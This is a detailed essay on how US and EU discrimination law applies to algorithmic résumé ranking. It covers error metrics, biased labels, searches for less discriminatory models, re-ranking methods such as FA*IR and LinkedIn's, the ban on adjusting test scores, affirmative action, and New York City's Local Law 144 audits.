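The score also has to predict job performance. Suppose its correlation with performance is 0.3, which is respectable for a hiring test, and that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A candidate who scores 2 points higher than another will be the better worker about 54% of the time. With a 10-point lead, this rises to 67%. Such a score is helpful for comparing the top of a long list with the bottom, but close to useless for choosing between candidates with similar scores.

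Software can hide this problem. New York's test produced thousands of tied scores, so the bunching was obvious. A model that gives one résumé 81.37 and another 81.32 breaks the tie, and the recruiter sees only that one applicant ranks 20th and the other 21st. The model may also give the same résumé the same score every time, which looks like perfect reliability. An auditor can estimate the error better by rewording résumés without changing the facts, or by retraining the model on a different sample of past workers. If applicants in places 15 and 35 often swap, the employer will struggle to defend a cut-off at 20 under *Guardians*.

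Employers can win these cases, as New York's state courts did in *Cuesta* after ranking applicants for jobs as court officers. About 58% of white candidates scored above 62, the lowest score that led to an appointment, compared with 38% of Black candidates. Leval at first upheld the test but not the ranking, then accepted the ranking too after asking for more evidence. The scores were widely spread, and the state had tried out its questions in advance to make sure they separated stronger candidates from weaker ones. The graded exam covered only about 10% of the skills and qualities the job required, but the state showed that officers learned most of the others on the job or in training, and pass-or-fail checks covered much of the rest.

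The state also followed its ranking loosely. It contacted 6,490 candidates in broad bands for 1,389 permanent jobs, and gave jobs first to those who quickly finished the remaining checks. Leval warned that formal score zones would only move the arbitrary line to the edge of each zone. That is true, but a top-20 cutoff also draws an arbitrary line.

The state had some criterion evidence, since people who did well on the 1982 exam also tended to do well on a 1986 exam for a more senior post. The claimants objected that one test can't validate another, and Leval didn't rely on this evidence. A software company that checks its résumé score against its own online assessment is open to the same objection.

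### What error metrics add

Error metrics look more useful than selection rates here because they account for who is qualified. Suppose 40 of the 120 men and 20 of the 80 women in the example are qualified for the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 20 |
| In the top 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Qualified and in the top 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 80% | 80% |
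| True positive rate (share of the qualified who are selected) | 30% | 20% |

Precision is equal for men and women, so the list satisfies predictive parity. It fails equal opportunity, because a qualified man is one and a half times as likely to reach the top 20 as a qualified woman. An employer would cite the first result and a claimant the second.

The employer's best evidence of criterion validity, which neither comparison uses, is that 16 of the top 20 applicants are qualified, while a random draw of 20 would include only six on average. A lottery would satisfy equal opportunity in the long run, since every qualified applicant would have a one in ten chance of selection, but no employer could show that its results were job related. An employer therefore can't use equal error rates in place of evidence of validity.

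Comparing errors can still help to locate the source of a gap. Each group's selection rate equals its share of qualified applicants, multiplied by its true positive rate and divided by its precision. Dividing the women's figures by the men's gives

impact ratio = 0.75 × 0.67 / 1.00 = 0.50

The 0.75 comes from the difference in qualification rates, since a quarter of the women and a third of the men are qualified. The employer can argue that this part of the gap reflects a real difference between the applicants. It can't make that argument about the 0.67, which is based only on qualified applicants. It could still attribute the 0.67 to chance, because choosing 16 of the 60 qualified applicants at random would produce four or fewer women about 31% of the time.

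Under the guidelines, a procedure may be unfair if one group tends to score lower without a matching difference in job performance. This test is closer to calibration than to equal opportunity. In the example, 16 of the 75 women below the top 20 are qualified (21%), as are 28 of the 105 men (27%). This rough check gives no sign that the women are better workers than their ranks suggest, so the same list could pass the guidelines' test and fail equal opportunity. Neither Title VII nor the EU directives give one test priority over the other. The lower true positive rate is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't prove that the employer has failed to justify it.

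### When the label is biased

All these figures depend on the label "qualified". Suppose the label comes from supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors underrated women so badly that it misses ten women who would do the job well. One of them is the fifth woman in the top 20, and the other nine rank lower. Then 30 women are actually qualified, including all five in the top 20. The women's precision is therefore 100%, not the measured 80%, and their true positive rate is 5/30, or 17%, not the measured 20%.

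The corrected figures show that women had to be better than men to reach the top 20. The supposed shortage of qualified women also disappears, since 37.5% of the women are qualified against 33% of the men. An auditor who used the supervisors' labels would have found equal precision and might have stopped there. A model trained on those labels would also reproduce the supervisors' mistake, and would do so more closely the better it predicted the labels.

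The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), where a North Carolina paper mill defended its tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' opinions. The supervisors had compared workers in pairs and judged which did the better job. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors meant by "better" or whether they all meant the same thing. The guidelines require employers to check performance measures for bias, particularly when groups differ on them, and to keep test scores from influencing the ratings. A retailer whose managers can see each new worker's score breaks the second rule, since a manager who expects a worker to do well may rate her more generously.

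The Court of Justice was blunter in *Danfoss*, the Danish pay case. It reasoned that if an employer rewards the quality of work and women are systematically paid less, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it is inconceivable that women's work is generally of lower quality. An EU employer that defends its ranking with performance ratings should therefore expect a court to examine the ratings too.

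Objective records can mislead too. The guidelines let employers use length of service as a criterion without a full job analysis, if they can show that it matters to them. But if a supervisor harasses women until they leave, women will have shorter service, and a model trained to predict length of service will rank female applicants lower.

### The bias-preservation argument

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell criticise error metrics more generally, because a model can satisfy them while copying whatever inequality is in its labels. They call such metrics "bias preserving". In the example, a model that reproduced its labels perfectly would put the 60 applicants labelled as qualified in the first 60 places. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity would all hold at that cut-off, but the selection rates would still be 33% for men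 and 25% for women. Demographic parity is different, since a perfect model can fail it. Wachter and her colleagues argue that EU equality law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to avoid adding to it, so companies that rely on bias-preserving metrics should have to justify that choice.

But some differences in the labels are real. If the label counts packing errors and the retailer has counted them fairly, ignoring it means hiring people who make more mistakes. Wachter and her colleagues can answer that an accurate label may still reflect earlier exclusion, for instance if warehouses rarely let women learn to drive forklifts. This is a fair point about society, but it doesn't mean the next employer has to make up for that exclusion. US and EU law both let employers defend a criterion that the job really requires, even when groups have had unequal chances to meet it. Calling a metric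 "bias preserving" also assumes that the gap in the labels is bias, which is usually what is in dispute.

Another difficulty is that a metric that ignores the labels doesn't repair them. Suppose the employer raised women's selection rate by taking the next few women on the list. The model would still be choosing which women, and the nine it overlooked might be nowhere near the top. Better labels would help them more. (In the United States, selecting people by sex would also risk a disparate treatment claim.)

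The argument is most persuasive when the labels record people's opinions, such as ratings, promotions or past hiring decisions. It is weaker when the labels record results that the employer can count and has good reason to care about. In either case, an employer that cites equal error rates has to defend its labels.

### Strict and lenient readings of business necessity

The validity needed to justify a ranking depends on how a court reads "business necessity". One of the strictest readings comes from *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, and about 12% of women passed compared with almost 60% of men. A federal appeals court held that a cut-off with such an effect must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. It rejected the argument that more fitness is always better.

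The authority still won in 2002, with evidence that people who passed the run met the job's physical standards 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed. Employers can therefore satisfy a strict standard, but *Lanning* is awkward for ranking, which depends on the idea that more is better. The case concerned a pass mark, and the guidelines allow ranking where the evidence supports it, so *Lanning* probably doesn't rule ranking out. But it suggests that an employer should be ready to explain why it needs the top 20 when all of the top 50 could do the job.

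Under the lenient reading that the Office of Legal Counsel now favours, a practice fails only if it has no plausible connection to the job. The retailer might then need only a sensible reason to think its score is relevant, not a validity study. Section 5(G) would lose most of its effect, because a plausible link supports a ranking about as well as it supports a pass mark.

The Office objects that the guidelines are too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" items in the documentation for a criterion validity study, 25 for a construct validity study and 19 for a content validity study. A small employer might well find this overwhelming. But many items are basic facts, such as when the study took place and whom it covered. A company that has trained a model on thousands of workers should already have most of them.

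The lenient reading may help employers less when they use opaque software than when they use ordinary tests. In 2018 the employment lawyer Mark Girouard told Quartz, a news site, about an audit of a résumé-screening tool. The tool treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the two best signs of good performance. Girouard's client decided not to use it. If the pattern had held up among new workers, it would have counted as evidence of criterion validity, even though nobody could explain it. An employer that had to offer a plausible connection between lacrosse and the job might have found that harder.

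## Finding a less discriminatory ranking and changing results lawfully

An employer can prove that its ranking predicts good work and still lose a Title VII case if it refuses an alternative that works equally well and disadvantages women less. The employer therefore has a reason to look for such an alternative before a claimant does. It can change the model before anyone applies, or it can reorder the list after the model has scored the applicants. Either change could put more women in the top 20, but US law treats the two very differently.

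### Equally accurate models

Suppose five men and five women apply for a job, and three of each would do it well. Model A selects all three capable men and one of the capable women. Model B selects two capable men and two capable women. Each model wrongly rejects two of the ten applicants, so both are 80% accurate, but model A has an impact ratio of 0.33 and model B has one of 1.00.

Equally accurate models can make different predictions, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. It is common because developers make many choices that hardly affect accuracy, such as which past workers to include in the training data. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that if a model has a disparate impact, its developer can almost always find an equally accurate one with a smaller impact. They accept that the improvement may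 be small. A larger improvement is possible when a model makes many mistakes, as hiring models do, because an equally accurate model can make different mistakes.

### How to search

The retailer with the warehouse could search in five steps:

1. Decide how to measure accuracy and how much of it the company would give up, before seeing any results.
2. Train a range of models, varying the features they use, the outcome they predict, the training data and the cut-off.
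3. Measure each model's accuracy and impact ratio on people whose records weren't used in training, and plot one against the other.
4. Discard any model that another model beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
5. Test the chosen model on fresh data that played no part in the choice.

An invented set of results might look like this:

| Model | Workers classified correctly | Impact ratio |
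|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 0.50 |
| Same design, retrained with a different random seed | 80% | 0.56 |
| No penalty for employment gaps | 80% | 0.78 |
| No gap penalty, and trained on packing errors instead of supervisors' ratings | 79% | 0.84 |
| No employment history at all | 70% | 0.95 |

Removing the gap penalty does not reduce accuracy, so the retailer can discard the first two models. If it decided in advance that it could give up one percentage point of accuracy, it would choose the model trained on packing errors. On fresh data, that model's ratio might be 0.79, because the model that does best in a comparison often does so partly by chance.

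Changing what a model predicts can reduce its disparate impact without new data. Black and colleagues cite research on US tax audits in which a model had a smaller disparate impact when it predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends also comparing different families of models, since most search methods only vary the settings within one family.

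### The limits of a search

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is reasonably likely to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. The definition includes "reasonably" because a claimant could always produce a useless model that outperforms the employer's on existing data. For example, a rule could select everyone who did well in the employer's old training data and everyone in its recent applicant data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and produce no gap on the recent data, but it wouldn't help the employer choose among new applicants. A court therefore has to judge whether an alternative would work on new people, and it should be more sceptical if the alternative is far more complicated than the original.

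An employer might object that a gap is unavoidable because more of the men are qualified. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is a good objection only for extremely accurate models. In a simple version of their result, a model's performance is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so a perfect model scores 1. If group 1 has the higher base rate, an alternative with no gap and no loss of performance exists as long as the original scores no more than

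1 − min(n₁/n₊, n₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, b₁ and b₂ are their base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants. In the 200-applicant example, a third of the 120 men and a quarter of the 80 women are qualified, which puts the limit at about 0.95. The employer's top 20 scores only 0.24. In principle, the employer could interview 12 qualified men and eight qualified women, which would be fairer and more accurate. The formula shows only that a better list exists, and to find it the employer would have to know who is qualified, which is what the model is meant to predict.

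Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, so the computation can become impractical as the number of applicants grows. Finding a model very close to the least discriminatory one is much easier, at least for an employer that knows everything about the population. It would be unreasonable to blame an employer for missing a tiny improvement, but if a claimant finds a large one, the employer probably didn't look very hard.

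They then tested a simple search on two standard data sets. They retrained the same type of model up to 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap on one sample and checked it on another. When the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the search reduced the gap between men and women by about one percentage point for one type of model, with slightly better performance. For another type, it reduced the gap by 4.5 points with no clear loss of performance. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no reliable difference.

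The version they chose often didn't have the smallest gap on the new data. A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that. Black and colleagues would let a claimant use a rejected model as evidence, but the company could still explain its choice. It is probably fairest to judge the company by what it knew when it chose.

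A company also needs to know when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that estimates, after each retraining, the most that another is likely to gain. On credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. A company could show a court this calculation, but it covers only repeated training of the same design, so the retailer could keep retraining its model without discovering that the gap penalty was the problem.

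### Who has to search

Black and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model with a disparate impact. They say it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found an equally good one with a smaller impact. Companies are much better placed to search than rejected applicants, who have neither the data nor the model. Some older authority supports this view. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative, and the Uniform Guidelines include a search for alternatives in a validity study.

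The argument is weaker as an account of current law, because in 1991 Congress left it to claimants to demonstrate an alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel reads that burden even more strictly. Still, a record of a careful search for alternatives would help an employer under almost any reading of business necessity.

The best-documented search involved Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every combination of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. Because measurements of performance are uncertain, it accepted alternatives whose performance fell within the original model's margin of error. Several alternatives met this standard and had smaller gaps in approval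 rates. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably reduce accuracy. The search had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about what "equally effective" means, and the law doesn't settle the question. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three standards that financial companies use. Some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model's performance, some use the margin of error, and some accept any model that beats an earlier version of their system. The first standard would allow the retailer's model with 79% accuracy, but a company that insisted on no loss would reject it.

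*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test that assumes no better alternative exists and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. This puts claimants at a disadvantage, because those with few records would often fail the test even if a better alternative existed.

Lenders search for less discriminatory alternatives more than most companies do. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others involved in US lending. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Lenders often sort possible features into red, yellow and green lists, where red features are banned and yellow ones need more analysis. Some lenders look much harder for alternatives than others. Regular inspections by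 regulators were the main reason lenders did this work. Employers face no similar inspections because the EEOC mostly waits for complaints. The pressure on lenders may now weaken, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has finalised its rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B.

### Re-ranking with FA\*IR

Re-ranking leaves the model alone and changes the order of its results. FA\*IR, whose statistical test appeared earlier, can also build a list:

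1. Put the protected group and everyone else in two queues, each in order of score.
2. Calculate the minimum number of protected candidates for every place in the list.
3. At each place, check whether the list would fall below that minimum. If it would, take the next protected candidate.
4. Otherwise, take whoever has the higher score at the front of the two queues.

XING's list of economists had a woman in first place and nine men after her. With a target of 40% women and no correction for repeated tests, FA\*IR requires two women in the first nine places. It would leave the first eight places unchanged and put the next woman ninth, even if several men had higher scores. The man in ninth place would move to tenth, and the man in tenth would drop out of the top ten.

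Zehlike and colleagues also calculate how much the ranking disadvantages each person, by comparing the person's score with the lowest score ranked above it. A man with 81 points who is ranked below a woman with 78 has a loss of three points. This calculation would also identify the people most likely to sue. They describe FA\*IR as a way to carry out positive action, the European term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group.

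### LinkedIn's re-ranker

LinkedIn has used re-ranking on a much larger scale. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the method LinkedIn added to its search tool for recruiters. The target for each gender is its share of the members who match the recruiter's search. If women are 40% of the matches, they must have at least four of the first ten places and eight of the first 20. When a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the software picks that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate among the genders that haven't reached their maximum.

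On the 200-applicant list, LinkedIn's method would put eight women in the top 20 and raise the impact ratio from 0.50 to 1.00. FA\*IR with the same 40% target would leave the top 20 unchanged, with five women, unless they were all near the bottom, because it corrects only gaps that are unlikely to be due to chance.

LinkedIn tested its method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The share of searches that met the minimum for each gender rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the more underrepresented gender's share rose from roughly 77% of its target to 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all recruiters on its platform worldwide.

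The test is good evidence that re-ranking didn't put recruiters off. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because the published results don't show whether women received a larger share of the messages. The target also treats everyone who matches a search as qualified. If a recruiter searches for ten years of unbroken experience, the women that requirement excludes don't count towards the target.

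*BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents a version of the method in IBM's free AIF360 toolkit, so anyone can now try it. The toolkit doesn't assess whether re-ranking is lawful where its users operate.

### Whether people choose differently

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju tested how re-ranking affects hiring choices. They recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates from the odd-job site TaskRabbit and chose four from each list in order of preference. Some participants saw lists of seven men and three women, while others saw the same lists with the sexes swapped. Each participant saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, a random order or the order from LinkedIn's method, which put the three women (or men) in second, fourth and sixth place. The figures below are for the lists with three women.

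| Job | Women as first choice: original, random, re-ranked | Women among all four choices: original, random, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3%, 22.0%, 27.7% | 23.3%, 27.3%, 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6%, 22.3%, 28.7% | 29.9%, 30.5%, 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7%, 24.5%, 27.8% | 28.5%, 31.3%, 32.9% |

Re-ranking had a large effect on who came first and a smaller one on who was chosen at all. For moving and shopping, a random order produced most of the increase across all four choices. This matters legally because a list can be shuffled without knowing anyone's sex.

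The effect of re-ranking also depended on candidates' records. In one list, the men had completed far more jobs than the women, and re-ranking raised women's share of selections for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another, the men and women had similar records but the women were in the last three places, and re-ranking raised their share from 11.9% to 21.6%. Re-ranking seems to help most when the original order separates candidates with similar records.

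The participants weren't real employers, and Sühr and colleagues deliberately chose lists that re-ranking could improve. All ten candidates also fitted on one page, so nobody had to scroll to find the women. On a real platform with hundreds of results, moving someone onto the first page might matter more.

Newer research on language models suggests that companies should measure a bias before they try to correct it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) examined 29 models and found that they favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. A company that assumed such a model was biased against women and moved them up the ranking would have increased the existing bias in their favour. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the signs of gender or race in a résumé altered its ranking,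 but that changes unrelated to either could alter it about as much. Where that happens, making the model more consistent may help more than re-ranking its results.

### The ban on adjusting scores

In the 1980s, many US state employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test and reported their scores as percentiles within their own racial group. A Black applicant and a white applicant with the same percentile could have quite different raw scores. Congress banned this practice, known as race norming, in the same 1991 Act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), employers may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

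If a model selects 30% of qualified men but only 20% of qualified women, a developer can equalise the rates by giving women a lower cut-off. This standard engineering technique might satisfy the equal opportunity metric exactly, but it would be unlawful if the score counts as an employment-related test.

Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores doesn't define "test", so an employer could argue that a résumé score isn't covered. That argument probably wouldn't make a re-ranked list lawful, because Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would still apply. The ban on adjusting scores covers referrals as well as hiring, so it could apply to a platform such as LinkedIn if a court treated the platform as an employment agency.

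Under federal law, moving a 60-year-old or a disabled applicant up a list is much safer than moving a woman up. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age discrimination law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act likewise doesn't let people without disabilities bring a claim because an employer preferred a disabled candidate.

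### Ricci and the design of a model

*Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, shows why timing matters. Of the 77 candidates who took the exam for promotion to lieutenant, 34 passed, but the ten who could be considered for the eight vacancies were all white.

The Supreme Court rejected two possible alternatives when it concluded that the city lacked strong evidence of liability. One was to give the oral exam more weight than the written one, but nobody had shown that this would be equally valid. The other was banding, which treats similar scores as ties. The justices wrote that adopting bands after seeing the results, to make minority scores appear higher, would have violated the ban on adjusting scores.

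But the opinion lets employers consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Black, Koepke and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who compares models by their racial impact makes no decision about any individual because of race. The chosen model then applies the same rule to every applicant.

Critics can reply that New Haven didn't classify individual firefighters either. It discarded everyone's results, and the Court still found disparate treatment because the city had acted on the racial pattern. A developer who rejects a model because too few women reach the top 20 is also acting on a pattern. The best answer is that the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, while nobody has yet earned a place under a model that the company is still designing. This answer is strong for a new system but weaker when the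 company updates one that applicants already know and rely on.

A school admissions case gives some support to neutral changes of this kind. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each local middle school, partly to increase diversity. The share of offers going to Asian American students fell from about 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The decision concerned the Constitution, not Title VII, so courts might not treat an employer the same way.

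| Technique | How it uses group data | Likely position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a feature that predicts nothing | To notice the problem | Lawful |
| Choose among equally accurate models before deployment | To compare whole models | Probably lawful, but disputed |
| Penalise group gaps while training a model | To set the weights that score everyone | Uncertain |
| Give men and women different cut-offs | To decide each person's result | Unlawful |
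| Re-rank applicants by sex or race | To decide each person's place | Unlawful, unless a valid affirmative action plan allows it |

Some choices in the second row are easier to defend than others. The retailer can justify dropping the gap penalty because the penalty predicted nothing and dropping it also helps men with gaps. If the retailer instead tried 100 random seeds and kept the one that selected the most women, its only reason for the choice would be the number of women.

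### Affirmative action in the United States

US law has allowed some employers to prefer women or minority candidates under a voluntary affirmative action plan. The leading case on sex, *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), involved a ranked list. In 1980, Paul Johnson and Diane Joyce sought promotion to road dispatcher at a California transport agency. Johnson had scored 75 in an interview and Joyce 73. The agency promoted Joyce, partly because none of its 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The Supreme Court upheld the decision because the plan addressed a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, set no quota and treated sex as one factor among several.

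An automatic re-ranker is harder to defend under *Johnson*, because it changes people's ranks whenever a target requires it. *Johnson* was also decided before the 1991 ban on adjusting scores, although Congress stated in the same Act that it wasn't changing the law on lawful affirmative action.

The Supreme Court has since become much less receptive to such preferences. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. The decision applied the Constitution and Title VI, so it doesn't directly govern private employers. But Title VII uses similar language about discrimination, and HR Dive reports that lawyers expected the ruling to discourage workplace programmes too. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that the ruling doesn't affect a search for better models, because the Court objected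 to letting race tip decisions about individual applicants. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

Two later changes make re-ranking riskier. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII claimants from majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof, so a man who loses an interview to re-ranking can sue on the same terms as a woman. According to *US federal* (Djuric, 2026), the EEOC cited *Ames* when it withdrew its affirmative action guidelines in 2026. The EEOC (2026) said the guidelines conflicted with the text of Title VII, which protects every individual.

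Employers lose the good-faith defence only for what they do after the rescission (DirectEmployers, 2026), and losing it didn't make every plan unlawful. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Johnson* and an earlier decision on training places for Black members of a steelworkers' union still stand. An employer could cite both decisions, but the current Court might well narrow or overrule them.

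### Positive action in Europe

EU law allows more positive action than US law now does, but it restricts automatic preferences. The city of Bremen gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women held fewer than half the posts. Eckhard Kalanke lost a promotion in its parks department under this rule. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice held that EU law does not permit rules that give women absolute and unconditional priority.

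Two years later, the Court accepted a similar rule in *Marschall*. A German state gave equally qualified women priority for promotion unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, therefore had a right to have his own circumstances considered. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a woman who was sufficiently qualified but less qualified than a man.

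LinkedIn's method looks unlawful by these standards if it decides who gets a job, because it gives priority automatically and can move a lower-scoring woman above a higher-scoring man. An employer might argue that scores of 81 and 78 are effectively equal because of measurement error. But the employer would then have to assess each candidate individually, as *Marschall* requires, which would make re-ranking much less convenient.

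The rules are looser for interviews. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of the interview places for qualified women where they were underrepresented. An interview gives someone a chance at the job but doesn't decide who gets it. A European employer that re-ranks only its interview list therefore has a reasonable argument that this is lawful, as long as everyone it moves up meets the job's requirements. National law may be stricter, because EU law permits positive action but doesn't require it.

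### Two more women in the top 20

The employer in the 200-applicant example could satisfy the four-fifths rule by replacing two men in the top 20 with the two highest-ranked women outside it, but in the United States that swap would probably be legally riskier than the original gap.

The two men would have lost interviews because of their sex, which is disparate treatment. The employer couldn't use business necessity as a defense, and it would struggle to meet the *Ricci* standard because the original gap wasn't statistically significant and a low ratio alone isn't strong evidence that the ranking was unlawful. If the score counts as a test, the swap would also violate the ban on altering test results.

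The employer has better options for the next round of hiring. It could remove the penalty for employment gaps if the penalty doesn't help predict job performance. Or, if it has evidence that everyone in the top 50 would do the job about equally well, it could announce in advance that it will draw 20 interviewees from them at random. In the example, the lottery would give an average ratio of 0.84 without anyone's sex affecting their chances. But if the employer adopted the lottery after seeing this year's list, in order to include more women, it would invite the objection that the Court raised to banding in *Ricci*.

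## What two mandated metrics achieved in practice

Employers and platforms rarely have to publish a group fairness metric, let alone meet one. The United States has two well-studied exceptions. New York City makes employers publish impact ratios for their hiring tools, and Meta's 2022 settlement of a housing case with the Justice Department limits how far an advertisement's audience may depart from a demographic target.

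### What New York requires

New York City began enforcing *Local Law 144 of 2021* in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer is responsible for the audit even if a software company built the tool. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the software company.

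The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of the two, which makes 23 ratios. For tools that give scores, the ratios compare how often each group scores above the median, a method with the weaknesses described earlier. Before using the tool, the employer must post the ratios on its website, along with the number of people in each group and the number whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

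Combining sex and race can reveal a gap that the separate figures hide, but some of the combined groups are very small. In the example in the city's rules, a résumé-screening tool has a ratio of 0.98 for women and at least 0.84 for every racial group. The ratio for Native American women is 0.79, but there were only 17 of them, of whom the tool selected 7. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

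Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool under this law. Asian women it rejected could still sue under other discrimination laws, and the published ratio would help their case. An employer that fails to audit or publish faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

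### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

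| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students couldn't see notices that employers sent to people after they applied, so the count of notices may be too low.

The study doesn't show whether the 95% of these employers without a public audit broke the law. An employer might use no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, or might have commissioned an audit and not published the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer had anything to publish. They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law didn't apply to them.

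Many of the 23 may be right. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60% needs no audit, while another using the same software with the weights reversed could need one. This is close to what Justice Powell predicted in *Teal*. A recruiter who reads down a ranked list may not know how much weight she gives to the order.

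This freedom probably affects which results the public sees. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published audits, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers on a companion study that many tools on the market do worse than that, and that some clients had paid for an audit but not published it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the students began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Withholding an audit can make financial sense, because a full year of daily violations would cost at most about $550,000, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help claimants bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

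In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. These audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an audit with up to 23 ratios, some based on a handful of people, can easily include a low one by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing all the men with all the women.

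### Pooled data and missing answers

An employer's published ratio may reveal little about that employer. An auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the combined results if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the employer with 200 applicants contributes its figures, 15 of 120 men and 5 of 80 women selected, to a pool in which the other employers selected 1,000 of 5,000 men and 960 of 4,800 women. Its own ratio is 0.50, but it can publish the pool's ratio of 1.00.

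Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the software company HireVue that seemed to share some of the same results. Pooling data from several employers may explain the overlap, but a job applicant reading one of these audits couldn't tell how much of it described the company she was applying to. Pooling does, however, give auditors enough people to draw some conclusions about small groups.

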